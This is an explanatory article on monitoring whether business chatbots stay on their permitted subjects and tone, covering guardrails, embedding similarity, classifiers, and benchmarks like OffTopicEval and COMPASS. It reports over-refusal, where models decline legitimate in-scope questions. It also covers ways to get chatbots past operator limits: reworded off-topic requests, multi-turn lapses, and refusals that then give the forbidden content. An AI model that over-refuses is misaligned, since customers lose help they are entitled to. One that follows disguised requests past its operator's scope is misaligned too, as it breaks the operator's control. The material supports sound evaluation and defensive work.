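# Checking whether chatbot replies stay on topic and in tone: topic checks, question–answer similarity and sentiment scores

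## What does it mean for a chatbot to stay on topic and in tone?

A chatbot is a program that replies to people's messages in ordinary language. Most new ones run on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text that can write about almost any subject. A company that puts a chatbot on its website usually needs it to cover far fewer subjects. An airline's customers have questions about flights, and the airline gains nothing when its chatbot writes poems or gives views on an election. Such companies want to know whether the replies keep to the permitted subjects, answer the customer's question and have the right tone. A busy chatbot produces more replies than staff could read, so companies use software to score them.

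The company that deploys a chatbot, called its operator, steers the language model mainly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that customers usually never see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of system prompts, sorts their contents into seven topics, including the model's areas of expertise and the tools it can use. Single-purpose and general-use prompts cover mostly the same topics, but persona comes up in over 40% of the passages in single-purpose prompts, compared with over 25% in general-use ones. The operator's servers also log customers' messages and the chatbot's replies, which people or software can examine afterwards.

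Suppose a retailer of household appliances runs a chatbot. Its system prompt limits the model to discussing orders, returns and warranties, and requires a friendly, plain tone. Those three subjects are the chatbot's scope, and anything else is off-topic. A reply can stay in scope even when the customer's message is off-topic. For example, if a customer asks for a poem, the chatbot can politely refuse and offer to help with an order.

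### Six replies from the retailer's logs

- (A) A customer asks how long they have to return a kettle, and the chatbot gives the correct period.
- (B) A customer asks for a script in the programming language Python, and the chatbot writes one that works.
- (C) A customer asks how to return a toaster. The chatbot explains it correctly and adds a remark about a political party.
- (D) A customer wants their money back for a year-old washing machine. The chatbot courteously promises a full refund, which the retailer does not offer.
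- (E) A customer asks for the second time where a parcel is. The chatbot gives the delivery day and calls the customer an idiot.
- (F) A customer writing about a cancelled order says that they no longer want to live. The chatbot responds with sympathy and points them to a helpline.

People who talk about a chatbot "going off the rails" tend to conflate three questions. Scope is whether the operator allows the chatbot to discuss the subject. Relevance is how well the reply fits the question, whether or not the question was within scope. Tone is the manner of the reply, such as polite, curt, warm or formal. Giving each question its own column shows how the six replies differ.

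| Reply | Subject in scope? | Addresses the message? | Manner right? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct answer on returns | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: Python script | no | yes | yes | no |
| C: returns answer with political remark | partly | mostly | mostly | no |
| D: promise of a refund that does not exist | yes | yes | yes | no |
| E: insult | yes | yes | no | no |
| F: helpline for a customer in distress | no | yes | yes | yes |

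A reply can also fail purely on relevance, which none of the six illustrates. If a customer asks how to return a toaster and the chatbot pleasantly gives the warranty terms for dishwashers, the subject is allowed and the tone is fine, but the reply doesn't answer the question.

The Python script is a failure only because the retailer's system prompt excludes it. Had the prompt merely described the chatbot as a helper for the shop's customers, the case would be open to argument, and the companies that make the models have given somewhat different guidance on it. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, an operator has told a chatbot to provide recipes and culinary advice, and a user asks for sports news. OpenAI treats the request as off-topic because it goes against the spirit of the operator's instructions,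 although no instruction forbids sport. The chatbot should say what it is for and offer help with cooking. (OpenAI reorganised the document around five values a year later, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.)

The equivalent document for Anthropic's Claude models leans more towards helping. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude, working as a customer service chatbot for a software product, can typically answer a general coding question, since the operator would probably want that too. The two examples differ less than they seem to, because a coding question is closer to a software product than football is to recipes. On either document's reasoning, it is hard to defend a washing machine seller's chatbot writing a Python script. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens* reports that developers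 got the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot to write Python code, and CX Foundation (2026) describes a similar case with Amazon's shopping assistant. An operator who cares about the boundary is better off writing it down, and Askell and Carlsmith explicitly let operators restrict Claude to their core use case.

The political remark poses a different problem because most of the reply is exactly what the customer needed. Anyone who gives the whole message a single verdict has to ignore either the useful part or the remark.

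The false refund promise is the most troublesome of the six because it passes on all three questions. Refunds are within the chatbot's scope, the reply answers the customer, and the customer will like the tone. But the promise is untrue, and the chatbot had no authority to make it. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar example, in which a car dealer's chatbot is allowed to offer the deals in a catalogue and a user orders it to sell a car for one dollar. The chatbot violates the spec if it cheerfully agrees, even though its reply is about car sales. To catch such replies, a check must compare them with the catalogue or the refund policy.

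For the insult and the helpline, the standard comes partly from outside the system prompt. Askell and Carlsmith list a few things that Claude should do by default, whatever the operator has written. It should maintain basic dignity towards users and ignore instructions to demean them. Where there is a risk to human life, it should always refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if it can say nothing more. The helpline reply is therefore right even though it is off-topic, and a check that treats every reply outside the permitted subjects as bad will count it as an error.

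The makers of monitoring tools do not always distinguish these questions. WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Features*, part of the documentation for the LangKit toolkit, recommends comparing each reply with the customer's message to find "irrelevant or off-topic responses". IBM's *Real-Time Guardrails* also includes a check on whether the reply addresses the question in a group that blocks "off-topic" replies. Both usages are natural English, but a Python script is a highly relevant answer to a request for one, so comparing the question with the answer gives the retailer no reason to object to the script.

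### Monitors and guardrails

A check can run before or after the customer sees the reply. A guardrail runs before. It examines the customer's message or the draft reply and can block either one. When it detects a problem, the service can stop the reply, try again or fall back on a safe default. A monitor scores logged messages and reports on them without changing anything, usually after the reply has been sent. Comet, whose product Opik offers both, calls monitoring "online evaluation". It describes guardrails and monitoring as complementary and says most teams use both.

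Guardrails also differ from the system prompt, which many operators assume is a sufficient safeguard. ClickHouse's *LLM guardrails* describes the difference as instruction versus enforcement. The prompt tells the model to stay on its subjects, and the model usually does. A guardrail is code outside the model, so its result does not depend on whether the model follows the prompt. One of ClickHouse's sample rules allows replies about billing and shipping and blocks all others. ClickHouse says a guardrail guarantees compliance "for whatever the check can detect", so an off-topic reply that the check misses can still reach the user.

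Applied to the retailer's chatbot, such a rule would allow only replies about orders, returns and warranties. If it worked as intended, it would block the Python script, but it would also block the helpline message, and a customer in crisis would get a stock sentence about orders and returns. A monitor with the same rule would have flagged the helpline message for a member of staff, who could dismiss the flag in a few seconds. But the monitor would have let the script reach the customer, and even with a better check for false promises, it would have reported the refund only after the customer had read it.

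This is why practitioners hold guardrails to a stricter standard. *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* (hamel.dev) recommends fast checks, typically taking no more than a few milliseconds, that use simple methods such as lists of forbidden words, pattern matching and small classifiers. They should target clear-cut, serious failures, and teams treat each wrongly blocked reply as a bug in the product because a user has seen it. IBM, by contrast, lets operators build a guardrail around a second language model, which can make finer distinctions but takes longer to answer.

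### Where the scores come from

Three techniques produce most of the scores, and each can serve a monitor or a guardrail.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model assigns to a text so that texts with related content get similar lists. "How do I send back a kettle?" and "Instructions for returning small appliances" share no words, but a good embedding model places them close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are drawn as arrows. It runs from 1 for arrows pointing in the same direction to -1 for arrows pointing in opposite directions. An operator can compare a reply with the question to help judge its relevance, or with example texts to help judge whether it is in scope, if someone has chosen the examples for that purpose.

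A classifier sorts a text into categories, usually with a score for each. Someone has to choose the categories beforehand, and the classifier can't assign a text to any others. According to WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Modules*, LangKit's topic classifier reports the label with the highest score, and its standard labels include law, finance, medical, education, politics and support. The retailer would have to replace these with its own. Other classifiers assess tone. LangKit's toxicity score measures how offensive a text is on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is well suited to checking for the insult.

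A language-model judge is a language model that grades or classifies a message against written criteria. The operator writes the criteria in ordinary sentences, so a judge can handle a rule such as "mark replies outside orders, returns and warranties, except where the customer may be in danger". IBM lets the operator either write the whole prompt or fill in a rubric with named options and a score for each. The messages the judge reads matter as much as the criteria. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings to chatbot users about the risks of AI, used a small model to assign each conversation one topic from a fixed list. The researchers gave the model only the users' messages because they wanted to know what people were looking for. The same setup would mislead the retailer, because the conversation with the Python request would get the same label even if the chatbot had refused, and the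 judge would not see the political remark.

LangKit can record a signal for each of the three questions, but its defaults directly cover only relevance and tone. The default metrics include the similarity between question and answer, a sentiment score (a number for how positive or negative the wording is) and toxicity. To measure scope directly, the operator must add the topic classifier. Another default module compares messages with stored examples, but only of refusals and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. The defaults would probably miss the Python script, because it fits the request and contains nothing rude.

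### Counting a check's mistakes

To find out how good a check is, someone has to compare its flags with people's judgements. Suppose the retailer's staff read 1,000 logged replies and mark 50 as failures of scope. Before counting, they have to decide whether the helpline message is acceptable, and they decide that it is. They then run an automatic check over the same replies.

| | Real failures | Acceptable replies | Total |
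|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real failures, here 40 of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of real failures that get flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that get flagged, here 40 of 950, or about 4.2%. Accuracy, the share of all replies on which the check and the staff agree, is 95%, but a check that never flags anything would also reach 95%.

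The F1 score combines precision and recall by dividing twice their product by their sum. Here it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62. An ordinary average would give too high a score to a check that flags every reply. On these data, such a check would have perfect recall but only 5% precision, so its ordinary average would be about 0.53 and its F1 about 0.10.

All these figures are calculated at a single threshold, the score at which the check flags a reply. Requiring a more suspicious score usually gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures. ROC-AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen acceptable reply, with ties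 counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

ROC-AUC does not depend on how common failures are, so it is convenient for comparing checks but a poor guide to how many alerts someone will have to read. If the retailer's check keeps its 80% recall and 4.2% false positive rate but only 5 in 1,000 replies are failures, it catches 4 of them and raises about 42 false alarms, so precision drops from 50% to about 9%. If the check is used as a monitor, someone reads those 42 messages unnecessarily, and if it is used as a guardrail, 42 customers don't receive a good answer that was already written.

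*PersonaDrift* (2025), a benchmark for monitoring people with dementia through their language, reports both F1 and ROC-AUC for detecting off-topic responses, meaning responses that drift away from the prompt and so lack relevance. The benchmark uses simulated logs with off-topic responses deliberately inserted, so the location of every one is known. A company with a live chatbot doesn't have these labels. Traceloop, which sells monitoring software, advises customers to track both the outputs that a guardrail wrongly blocked and the violations it missed. The missed violations take far more work to find. Measuring precision requires someone to read the 80 flagged replies, while measuring recall also requires checking the other 920, where a random sample of 100 would include, on average, about one of the ten failures.

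## How often do chatbots answer questions outside their assigned subject?

No one appears to have published the share of off-topic replies in a live chatbot's logs. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, in which researchers set up their own chatbots and send them questions already labeled as in-scope or off-topic. Results vary widely. In the largest such test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.9% of plainly off-topic questions, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the same instructions, refused 7.9%.

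A chatbot can also refuse a question it should answer, which researchers call over-refusal. For the retailer, this is just as much a failure, because a customer who can't find out from the chatbot how to return a kettle has to phone the shop instead.

### How OffTopicEval works

Those results come from *OFFTOPICEVAL* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose chatbots, including a bank's helper, a travel booking assistant and a medical scheduler. These prompts are far more explicit than the retailer's. The bank helper's, for example, lists allowed and forbidden behaviour, gives a stock sentence for declining everything else, and adds sample replies and warnings about users who try to get round the rules. The researchers ran the prompts on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones.

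Each chatbot received 50 questions that ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people all judged to be in scope. The 3,351 plain off-topic questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as anatomy, law and mathematics. A small model had screened out questions that seemed relevant, but it compared each question with only one of the 21 chatbots, so a few may be less off-topic for the others than intended. For the last set, another model reworded every exam question to look like a request within the chatbot's scope while still asking for the same thing. Each open-weight model received all three sets in English, Chinese and Hindi, a total of over 220,000 questions.

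Lei and colleagues use the term operational safety for the ability to accept in-scope questions and refuse off-topic ones. They score it as the harmonic mean of two percentages, the same calculation as the F1 score:

Operational safety = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the share of in-scope questions that the model accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and reworded off-topic questions. In English, OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120B) accepted 99.32% of in-scope questions. It refused 80.42% of plain off-topic questions and 35.82% of reworded ones. Its R is (80.42 + 35.82) / 2 = 58.12, and its score is 2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33.

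A chatbot scores 0 if it answers every question or refuses every question. The formula also weights the reworded questions and the plain ones equally, which lowers most models' scores.

### What the models did

In the paper's detailed results, three large open-weight models failed to refuse an average of 12.24% of plain off-topic questions and 82.96% of reworded ones. The introduction gives the second figure as 70.72%, but that is the percentage-point drop in the average refusal rate, from 87.76% on plain questions to 17.04% on reworded ones.

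The largest tested versions of Llama-3.3, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 are also better than average on plain out-of-scope questions. On average, the twelve open-weight models in the main English comparison miss 30.3% of plain out-of-scope questions and 74.2% of reworded ones. They also wrongly refuse 11.8% of in-scope questions.

The table gives rounded English results for the six closed models and six of the open-weight ones. The number in brackets is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

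| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Operational safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 99% | 37% | 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 98% | 93% | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
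| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99% | 80% | 36% | 73 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 74% | 94% | 18% | 64 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 100% | 25% | 2% | 24 |

Models with similar scores can fail in opposite ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral (24B) both scored about 80, but Flash-Lite answered most of the reworded off-topic questions, while Mistral refused more than a quarter of legitimate questions. Unlike the other models, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused far more reworded questions than plain ones, perhaps because the rewording looked like manipulation and the plain exam questions looked harmless.

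Larger models scored higher only up to a point. Among the Qwen-3 models that reply directly, the versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters scored 31 and 17, and the 8-billion version scored 79, slightly more than the 235-billion version. Qwen-3 versions that write out their reasoning first did worse on average, refusing 50% of plain off-topic questions compared with 74% for the direct ones. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model more chances to justify answering, but their data are mixed. With reasoning, the 32-billion version's refusal rate fell from 97% to 38%, while the 30-billion version's rose from 82% to nearly 100%.

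Rewording lowered the refusal rate by an average of 43.9 percentage points in English, 30.9 in Chinese and 25.4 in Hindi. The smaller drop in Hindi doesn't always help Hindi speakers, because some models refuse more questions of every kind in that language. Mistral (24B) refused 97% of the reworded questions in Hindi but accepted only 49% of the in-scope ones.

One lapse can also lead to others in the same conversation. In a follow-up test with a human resources chatbot, the researchers first sent a reworded off-topic question that the model was likely to answer, then a plain off-topic one. Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 99.6% of the plain questions when they came alone, but 53.0% when they followed a reworded one. The refusal rates of Gemma-3 (27B) and Mistral (24B) hardly changed. The researchers also got two top closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to answer a programming question that their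 system prompts ruled out, after making further changes to disguise it.

### Reminding the model of its instructions

Lei and colleagues suspected that the user's message, which comes right before the reply, weakens the effect of the system prompt, so they tried adding a short instruction after the message. One version, prompt grounding, instructs the model to set aside the preceding text and return to the system prompt. The other, query grounding, instructs it to restate the user's question in its simplest form, which removes misleading wording. Both versions also make the model first state whether it will answer, and some of the benefit may come from that.

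The benefit was large for some models. Prompt grounding raised the score of Llama-3.3 (70B) from 54 to 95, and the model still accepted 98% of in-scope questions. Query grounding raised its score to 77. GPT-5, which had less room to improve, gained about three points from either method.

Elsewhere the reminder mostly made models refuse questions they should have answered, a problem that testing with only off-topic messages would miss. With prompt grounding, Gemma-3 (27B) refused 69% of the reworded questions, up from 18%, but its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 74% to 37% and its overall score fell 13 points. Acceptance of in-scope questions also fell from 97% to 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 67% to 19% for Mistral (24B) in Hindi.

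The system prompt involves a similar trade-off. Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 18% of plain off-topic questions when given only the first of the prompt's eight parts, 85% when given six parts, and 71% when given all eight. Writing the boundary down therefore helps, but more text is not always better. As the prompt grew from one part to eight, the share of in-scope questions that Mistral (24B) accepted fell from 91% to 72%.

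### Forbidden questions close to the business

Many operators have more reason to worry about subjects close to the permitted ones, such as investment advice from a bank's chatbot, than about unrelated ones such as anatomy. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such closely related subjects with system prompts for eight simulated organisations, each with a list of allowed and forbidden behaviour. The seven models in the main comparison correctly handled 97.5% to 99.8% of plain allowed questions, but only 13.0% to 39.6% of plain forbidden ones.

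GPT-5 has the lowest figure, though it refused 98% of the plain off-topic questions in OffTopicEval. Much of the gap is probably due to how close the subjects are. The marking is also stricter, because a reply to a forbidden question counts as correct only if it explicitly refuses and breaks none of the organisation's rules, so even a harmless general answer fails.

Choi and colleagues also sent forbidden questions in disguise. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 failed on these, over 60% of the failed replies began with a refusal but then supplied the forbidden content. A monitor that looks for refusal wording would count those replies as successes.

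Firmer instructions to refuse, placed in the system prompt, made almost no difference. Adding a small separate model to screen messages before they reached the chatbot had a large effect. For GPT-5, it raised correct handling of plain forbidden questions from 13.0% to 96.7%, but lowered correct handling of allowed questions that merely resemble forbidden ones from 96.6% to 37.2%. In one such allowed question, a person whose colleague has collapsed asks a hospital's chatbot for the number of the emergency cardiac unit. This sounds like a request for a diagnosis, which the chatbot must not give, but the person is asking only for contact details.

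The closest evidence for 2026 models comes from *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on written rules for 30 invented companies. When only one rule applied to a request, the five models checked made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of cases. When a request mixed an allowed part with a forbidden part, error rates across all nine models ranged from 13.2% for GPT-5.5 to 46.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

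A customer of the appliance retailer might ask in one message how to return a toaster and which party to vote for. The right reply explains the return and declines to answer the voting question. Liu and colleagues count it as an error if the chatbot either refuses the whole message or answers all of it.

These rates are for hard cases, because the researchers picked requests likely to make a model follow one rule but break another. On 200 replies that people had labelled, their automatic judge missed 30.4% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the correct replies. If it erred at the same rates on every model, correcting for its mistakes would leave the rate near 13% for GPT-5.5 but raise it to about 64% for DeepSeek-V3.2. None of these tests covers models released in the second half of 2026.

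### From test questions to real customers

Real off-topic messages rarely look like the exam questions in MMLU, so a model's refusal rate on MMLU is a poor guide to how it handles them. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit their work to the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the structures of proteins and other large molecules. The assistant's guardrail has instructions to turn away sales pitches, vendor registrations, job applications and spam.

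The benchmark also has a much higher share of off-topic questions than a shop would receive, since customers mostly ask about the shop. OffTopicEval has 3,351 plain off-topic questions for every 50 in-scope ones, and *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), which reuses part of the benchmark, uses 50 of each per chatbot. If the retailer received 980 in-scope messages and 20 plainly off-topic ones, and the models performed as they did on the benchmark, GPT-4o mini would refuse about 345 in-scope questions and answer at most one off-topic one. Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse one in-scope question and answer 18 off-topic ones. GPT-4o mini has the better operational safety score, 77 against 60, but the retailer should prefer it only if an off-topic answer does at least 19 times as much harm as a wrongly refused question.

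Chatbots on live websites do give off-topic replies. The Information's *corporate chatbots gone wild* reports that the chatbot of Glean, a company that sells AI search software, advised a reporter on how much vodka to buy for a party. A reporter's experiments can't show how often this happens, however. The public chatbots of three American cities mishandled 44 of the 90 mixed requests that Liu and colleagues sent them, but this doesn't give a rate either, because the researchers had again written the requests to be difficult.

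The closest figure from ordinary use comes from 1,000 real exchanges with one unnamed company's chatbots, which Liu and colleagues had people label. The chatbots handled 17.4% of them wrongly. The error rate was 2.2% where no rule clearly applied, 9.4% where one rule did and 29.0% where several did. Nearly half of the exchanges fell into the last group, so mixed requests are common outside the laboratory as well. But the 17.4% covers every kind of error, including skipped identity checks and missed transfers to staff, and Liu and colleagues didn't count off-topic answers or wrongly refused questions separately.

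## How is the similarity between a question and an answer measured?

To find out how its chatbot is doing, the appliance retailer has to score its own logs, because published error rates don't cover that chatbot. The similarity between each customer's message and the reply is one of the easiest scores to compute. It requires no list of permitted subjects, labelled examples or reference answer. It is meant to measure relevance, but it measures only whether the two texts have related content.

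### The calculation

The software embeds the question and the answer, computes the cosine similarity between the two embeddings and compares it with a threshold. For a question q and an answer a, the formula is:

cos(q, a) = (q · a) / (‖q‖ × ‖a‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the first number in q times the first in a, plus the second times the second, and so on. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

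Suppose a model assigns the embedding (2, 1, 0) to "How do I return a kettle?" and (1, 1, 0) to a reply that explains how. Real embeddings are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same. The dot product is 2×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 3, and the lengths are √5 and √2, so the cosine is 3 / (√5 × √2), or about 0.95. If the chatbot instead replies with a fact about volcanoes, and the model assigns that reply (0, 1, 3), the dot product is 1 and the lengths are √5 and √10. The cosine is then 1 / (√5 × √10), or about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the first reply passes and the check flags the second.

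Because the formula divides by the lengths, only the direction of each list affects the score. An answer at (10, 10, 0) would get the same 0.95 as the one at (1, 1, 0). Swapping the question and the answer doesn't change the score either. A reply that just repeated the question would score a perfect 1, which is one of several ways a high score can mislead.

### Two tools that compute it

LangKit computes the score, response.relevance_to_prompt, with a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. WhyLabs illustrates it with a question about the primary function of mitochondria and the reply that the Eiffel Tower is a landmark in Paris. The documentation gives neither the resulting score nor a threshold. LangKit only records the score, and the operator has to decide what counts as low.

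LLM Guard, a toolkit from the security company Protect AI, uses the same calculation as a guardrail. Its *Relevance Scanner* page gives the same mitochondria example and marks the reply as invalid. By default, the scanner uses a different embedding model, bge-base-en-v1.5, and the sample code sets the threshold at 0.5. In Protect AI's own speed tests, which used short inputs, the scanner took an average of 142 milliseconds on one ordinary Amazon server. Converting the model to ONNX, a format for running models efficiently, cut this to 36 milliseconds. That is still slower than the few milliseconds that hamel.dev recommends for a guardrail, but a customer would hardly notice the delay.

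The Eiffel Tower example is an easy case because the reply has nothing to do with the question. Suppose instead that a customer asks how to return a toaster and gets the warranty terms for dishwashers. Both texts are about household appliances and the shop's obligations, so their similarity will probably be much higher than in the Eiffel Tower example, even though the reply is no more helpful to the customer.

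Neither tool is still in active development. LLM Guard's code repository became read-only on July 9, 2026, after Palo Alto Networks had bought Protect AI, according to Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post for a company that sells a competing product. In *LLM Guard*, Cankurt dates the last release to May 2025 and advises new users to choose a maintained alternative such as NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI. Plenty of software still depends on LLM Guard. pepy.tech's download statistics page, *llm-guard*, showed about 270,000 downloads in 30 days shortly before the archiving, though automated installations often inflate such counts.

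LangKit's repository remains public, but its latest version, v0.0.35, was released on November 6, 2024 (SourceForge, *LangKit release v0.0.35*, 2024). PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still listed that version as the newest in November 2026. GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under the radar acquisition* reports that WhyLabs was discontinuing operations and that its founders had moved to Apple.

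An operator can still install both tools, or rebuild the calculation in a few lines of code with a maintained embedding model. The threshold may then need to change, because another model may give the same pair of texts a very different score.

### Ragas and the reconstructed question

A good answer contains information that the question lacks, which makes comparing the two directly awkward. Ragas, a widely used evaluation toolkit, avoids this problem by comparing the question with other questions. Its developers built it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages in the operator's documents and gives them to the language model along with the user's question. But the relevance metric needs only the question and the reply, so it works for any chatbot.

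As Ragas' *Response Relevancy* explains, a language model reads the reply and writes several questions that it could be answering. The software embeds these questions and the user's real question, computes the cosine similarity between the real question and each generated one, and takes the average:

Response relevancy = (1/N) × [cos(g₁, q) + cos(g₂, q) + … + cos(g_N, q)]

Here q is the embedding of the real question, g₁ to g_N are the embeddings of the generated questions, and N is 3 unless the operator changes it. The result is usually between 0 and 1, although a cosine can be negative. The reasoning is that if a reply answers the question, someone who sees only the reply should be able to work out the question.

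In Ragas' main example, a user asks where France is and what its capital is. If the reply says only that France is in western Europe, the generated questions will all be about location and won't mention a capital, so they match the user's question less closely than if the reply had also named Paris. In another example, a user asks when the first Super Bowl was, and a reply giving a date in January 1967 scores 0.917. The metric doesn't check facts, so a reply with the wrong year would probably lead to much the same questions and a similar score.

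Irrelevant additions should also lower the score. For example, the retailer's reply might explain how to return a toaster and then comment on a political party. If the language model generates two questions about returns and one about the party, and their similarities to the customer's question are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.14, the average is 0.70. The remark lowers the score by about 0.3, but the reply would still pass a threshold of 0.5. If all three generated questions were about returns, the remark would not lower the score at all.

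Very short replies can score low for the opposite reason. If a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle and the chatbot answers "30 days", the answer is complete, but nobody could reconstruct the question from it.

#### Why a refusal scores zero

The basic method can give a high score to a reply that doesn't help the customer. For example, "I'm not sure how long you have to return a kettle" contains the whole question, so a language model could reconstruct the question almost perfectly. Ragas therefore also has the model judge whether the reply is noncommittal. The prompt, which GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* reproduces, defines a noncommittal answer as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous" and gives "I don't know" as an example. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* describes a reimplementation that follows Ragas' logic and sets the final score to 0, regardless of the similarities, if the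 model marks the reply as noncommittal every time it generates a question.

This closes the loophole but gives low scores to correct refusals from a chatbot with a narrow scope. When a customer asks for a poem, the retailer wants the chatbot to say that it can only help with orders, returns and warranties. If the language model classifies that reply as evasive, it gets 0. If not, the generated questions will be something like "What can you help me with?", which is not much like a request for a poem, so the score will still be low. But the Python script should score well, because the customer's request is easy to guess from it.

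The average score can rise when the chatbot starts answering questions it should refuse. Suppose the retailer's chatbot answers 980 in-scope questions with a mean score of 0.85 and correctly refuses 20 off-topic ones, each of which scores 0. The overall mean is 0.833. If the chatbot then answers all 20 off-topic questions, and those replies also average 0.85, the overall mean rises to 0.85, which would look like a small improvement on the retailer's dashboard.

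The retailer could separate refusals from the other replies before averaging. LangKit's comparison with stored refusals might help. But some replies open with a refusal and then supply the forbidden content, so someone would still have to check a sample.

### How well the scores match people's judgements

Researchers usually test an automatic score by computing its correlation with human ratings of the same replies. The Pearson correlation runs from -1 to 1, where 1 means the scores and ratings rise together in an exact straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

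Early scores matched people's ratings poorly. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) examined several that compare a chatbot's reply with a reference reply, usually the one a person gave in the original conversation. Some count shared words, and others compare embeddings. On Twitter conversations, the three embedding scores correlated only 0.18 to 0.20 with people's ratings. The best result, 0.39, came from a count of shared words and word pairs, but it fell to 0.13 when the researchers removed punctuation and very common words. On technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, which are closer to the retailer's business, no score had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings.

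One reason is that a conversation can continue in many good ways. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and the chatbot's reply accepts. Both are reasonable, but they have no words in common. A live chatbot also has no reference replies for its customers' questions.

In *RUBER*, Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017) added a score that instead compares the reply with the user's message. They trained a small neural network on about 1.4 million exchanges from the Chinese forum Douban, without any human ratings. For each message, they gave the network the real reply and a randomly chosen one, and trained it to score the real reply higher by at least a fixed margin. The network therefore learned which replies tend to follow which messages, rather than which texts are similar.

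The researchers then had nine volunteers rate replies from two chatbots as bad, borderline or good. One chatbot picked its replies from a stored collection and the other wrote its own. The table shows the Pearson correlations with the volunteers' ratings. The last row shows how well the volunteers agreed with one another on average.

| Score | Chatbot that picks replies | Chatbot that writes replies |
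|---|---|---|
| Cosine between message and reply | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Trained network | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Volunteers with one another | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The method in the first row is the closest to what LangKit and LLM Guard compute, although the embeddings in 2017 were much cruder. Tao and colleagues say this method did worse because cosine mainly captures similarity, while a message and a good reply can be related in more complicated ways. The last row helps put the network's results in context, since the volunteers often disagreed about what made a good reply, which limits how well any score could match their ratings.

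Better embeddings improved the trained network. *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) tested 12 versions on 300 pairs of messages and replies, each rated by three people. The original design from RUBER reached a correlation of 0.28 with those ratings. The other versions ranged from 0.04 to 0.55, and the best one used BERT, a language model whose embedding of a word depends on the words around it. Adding a comparison with a reference reply made the results worse, so operators who have no references lose nothing by leaving it out.

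A correlation of 0.55 is useful for comparing two chatbots over thousands of replies, but it's weak evidence about any single reply. Squaring it gives about 0.30, so a straight-line prediction from the score would account for only about 30% of the variation in people's ratings. It is unclear how well these results apply to current chatbots. One reply in the 2019 data answers a hotel desk's offer of help with "No, it was nothing to leave." Modern chatbots rarely write such nonsense, so their failures are subtler and harder to detect, though better embedding models should make them easier to detect.

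#### The telecom study

Ragas came later and uses a much more capable language model, but its relevance scores conflicted with experts' judgements in telecoms. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, tested the metric at the equipment maker Ericsson on 715 questions that experts had written from telecom standards. The software didn't show how it had reached its scores, so the researchers modified it to save every intermediate step, including the generated questions.

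Some of these questions were wrong, and others merely rephrased the reply. But the researchers object mainly to treating a cosine similarity as if it had a fixed meaning. They cite earlier research showing that some embedding models give high similarities even to random pairs of sentences, and that it is hard to set a similarity threshold.

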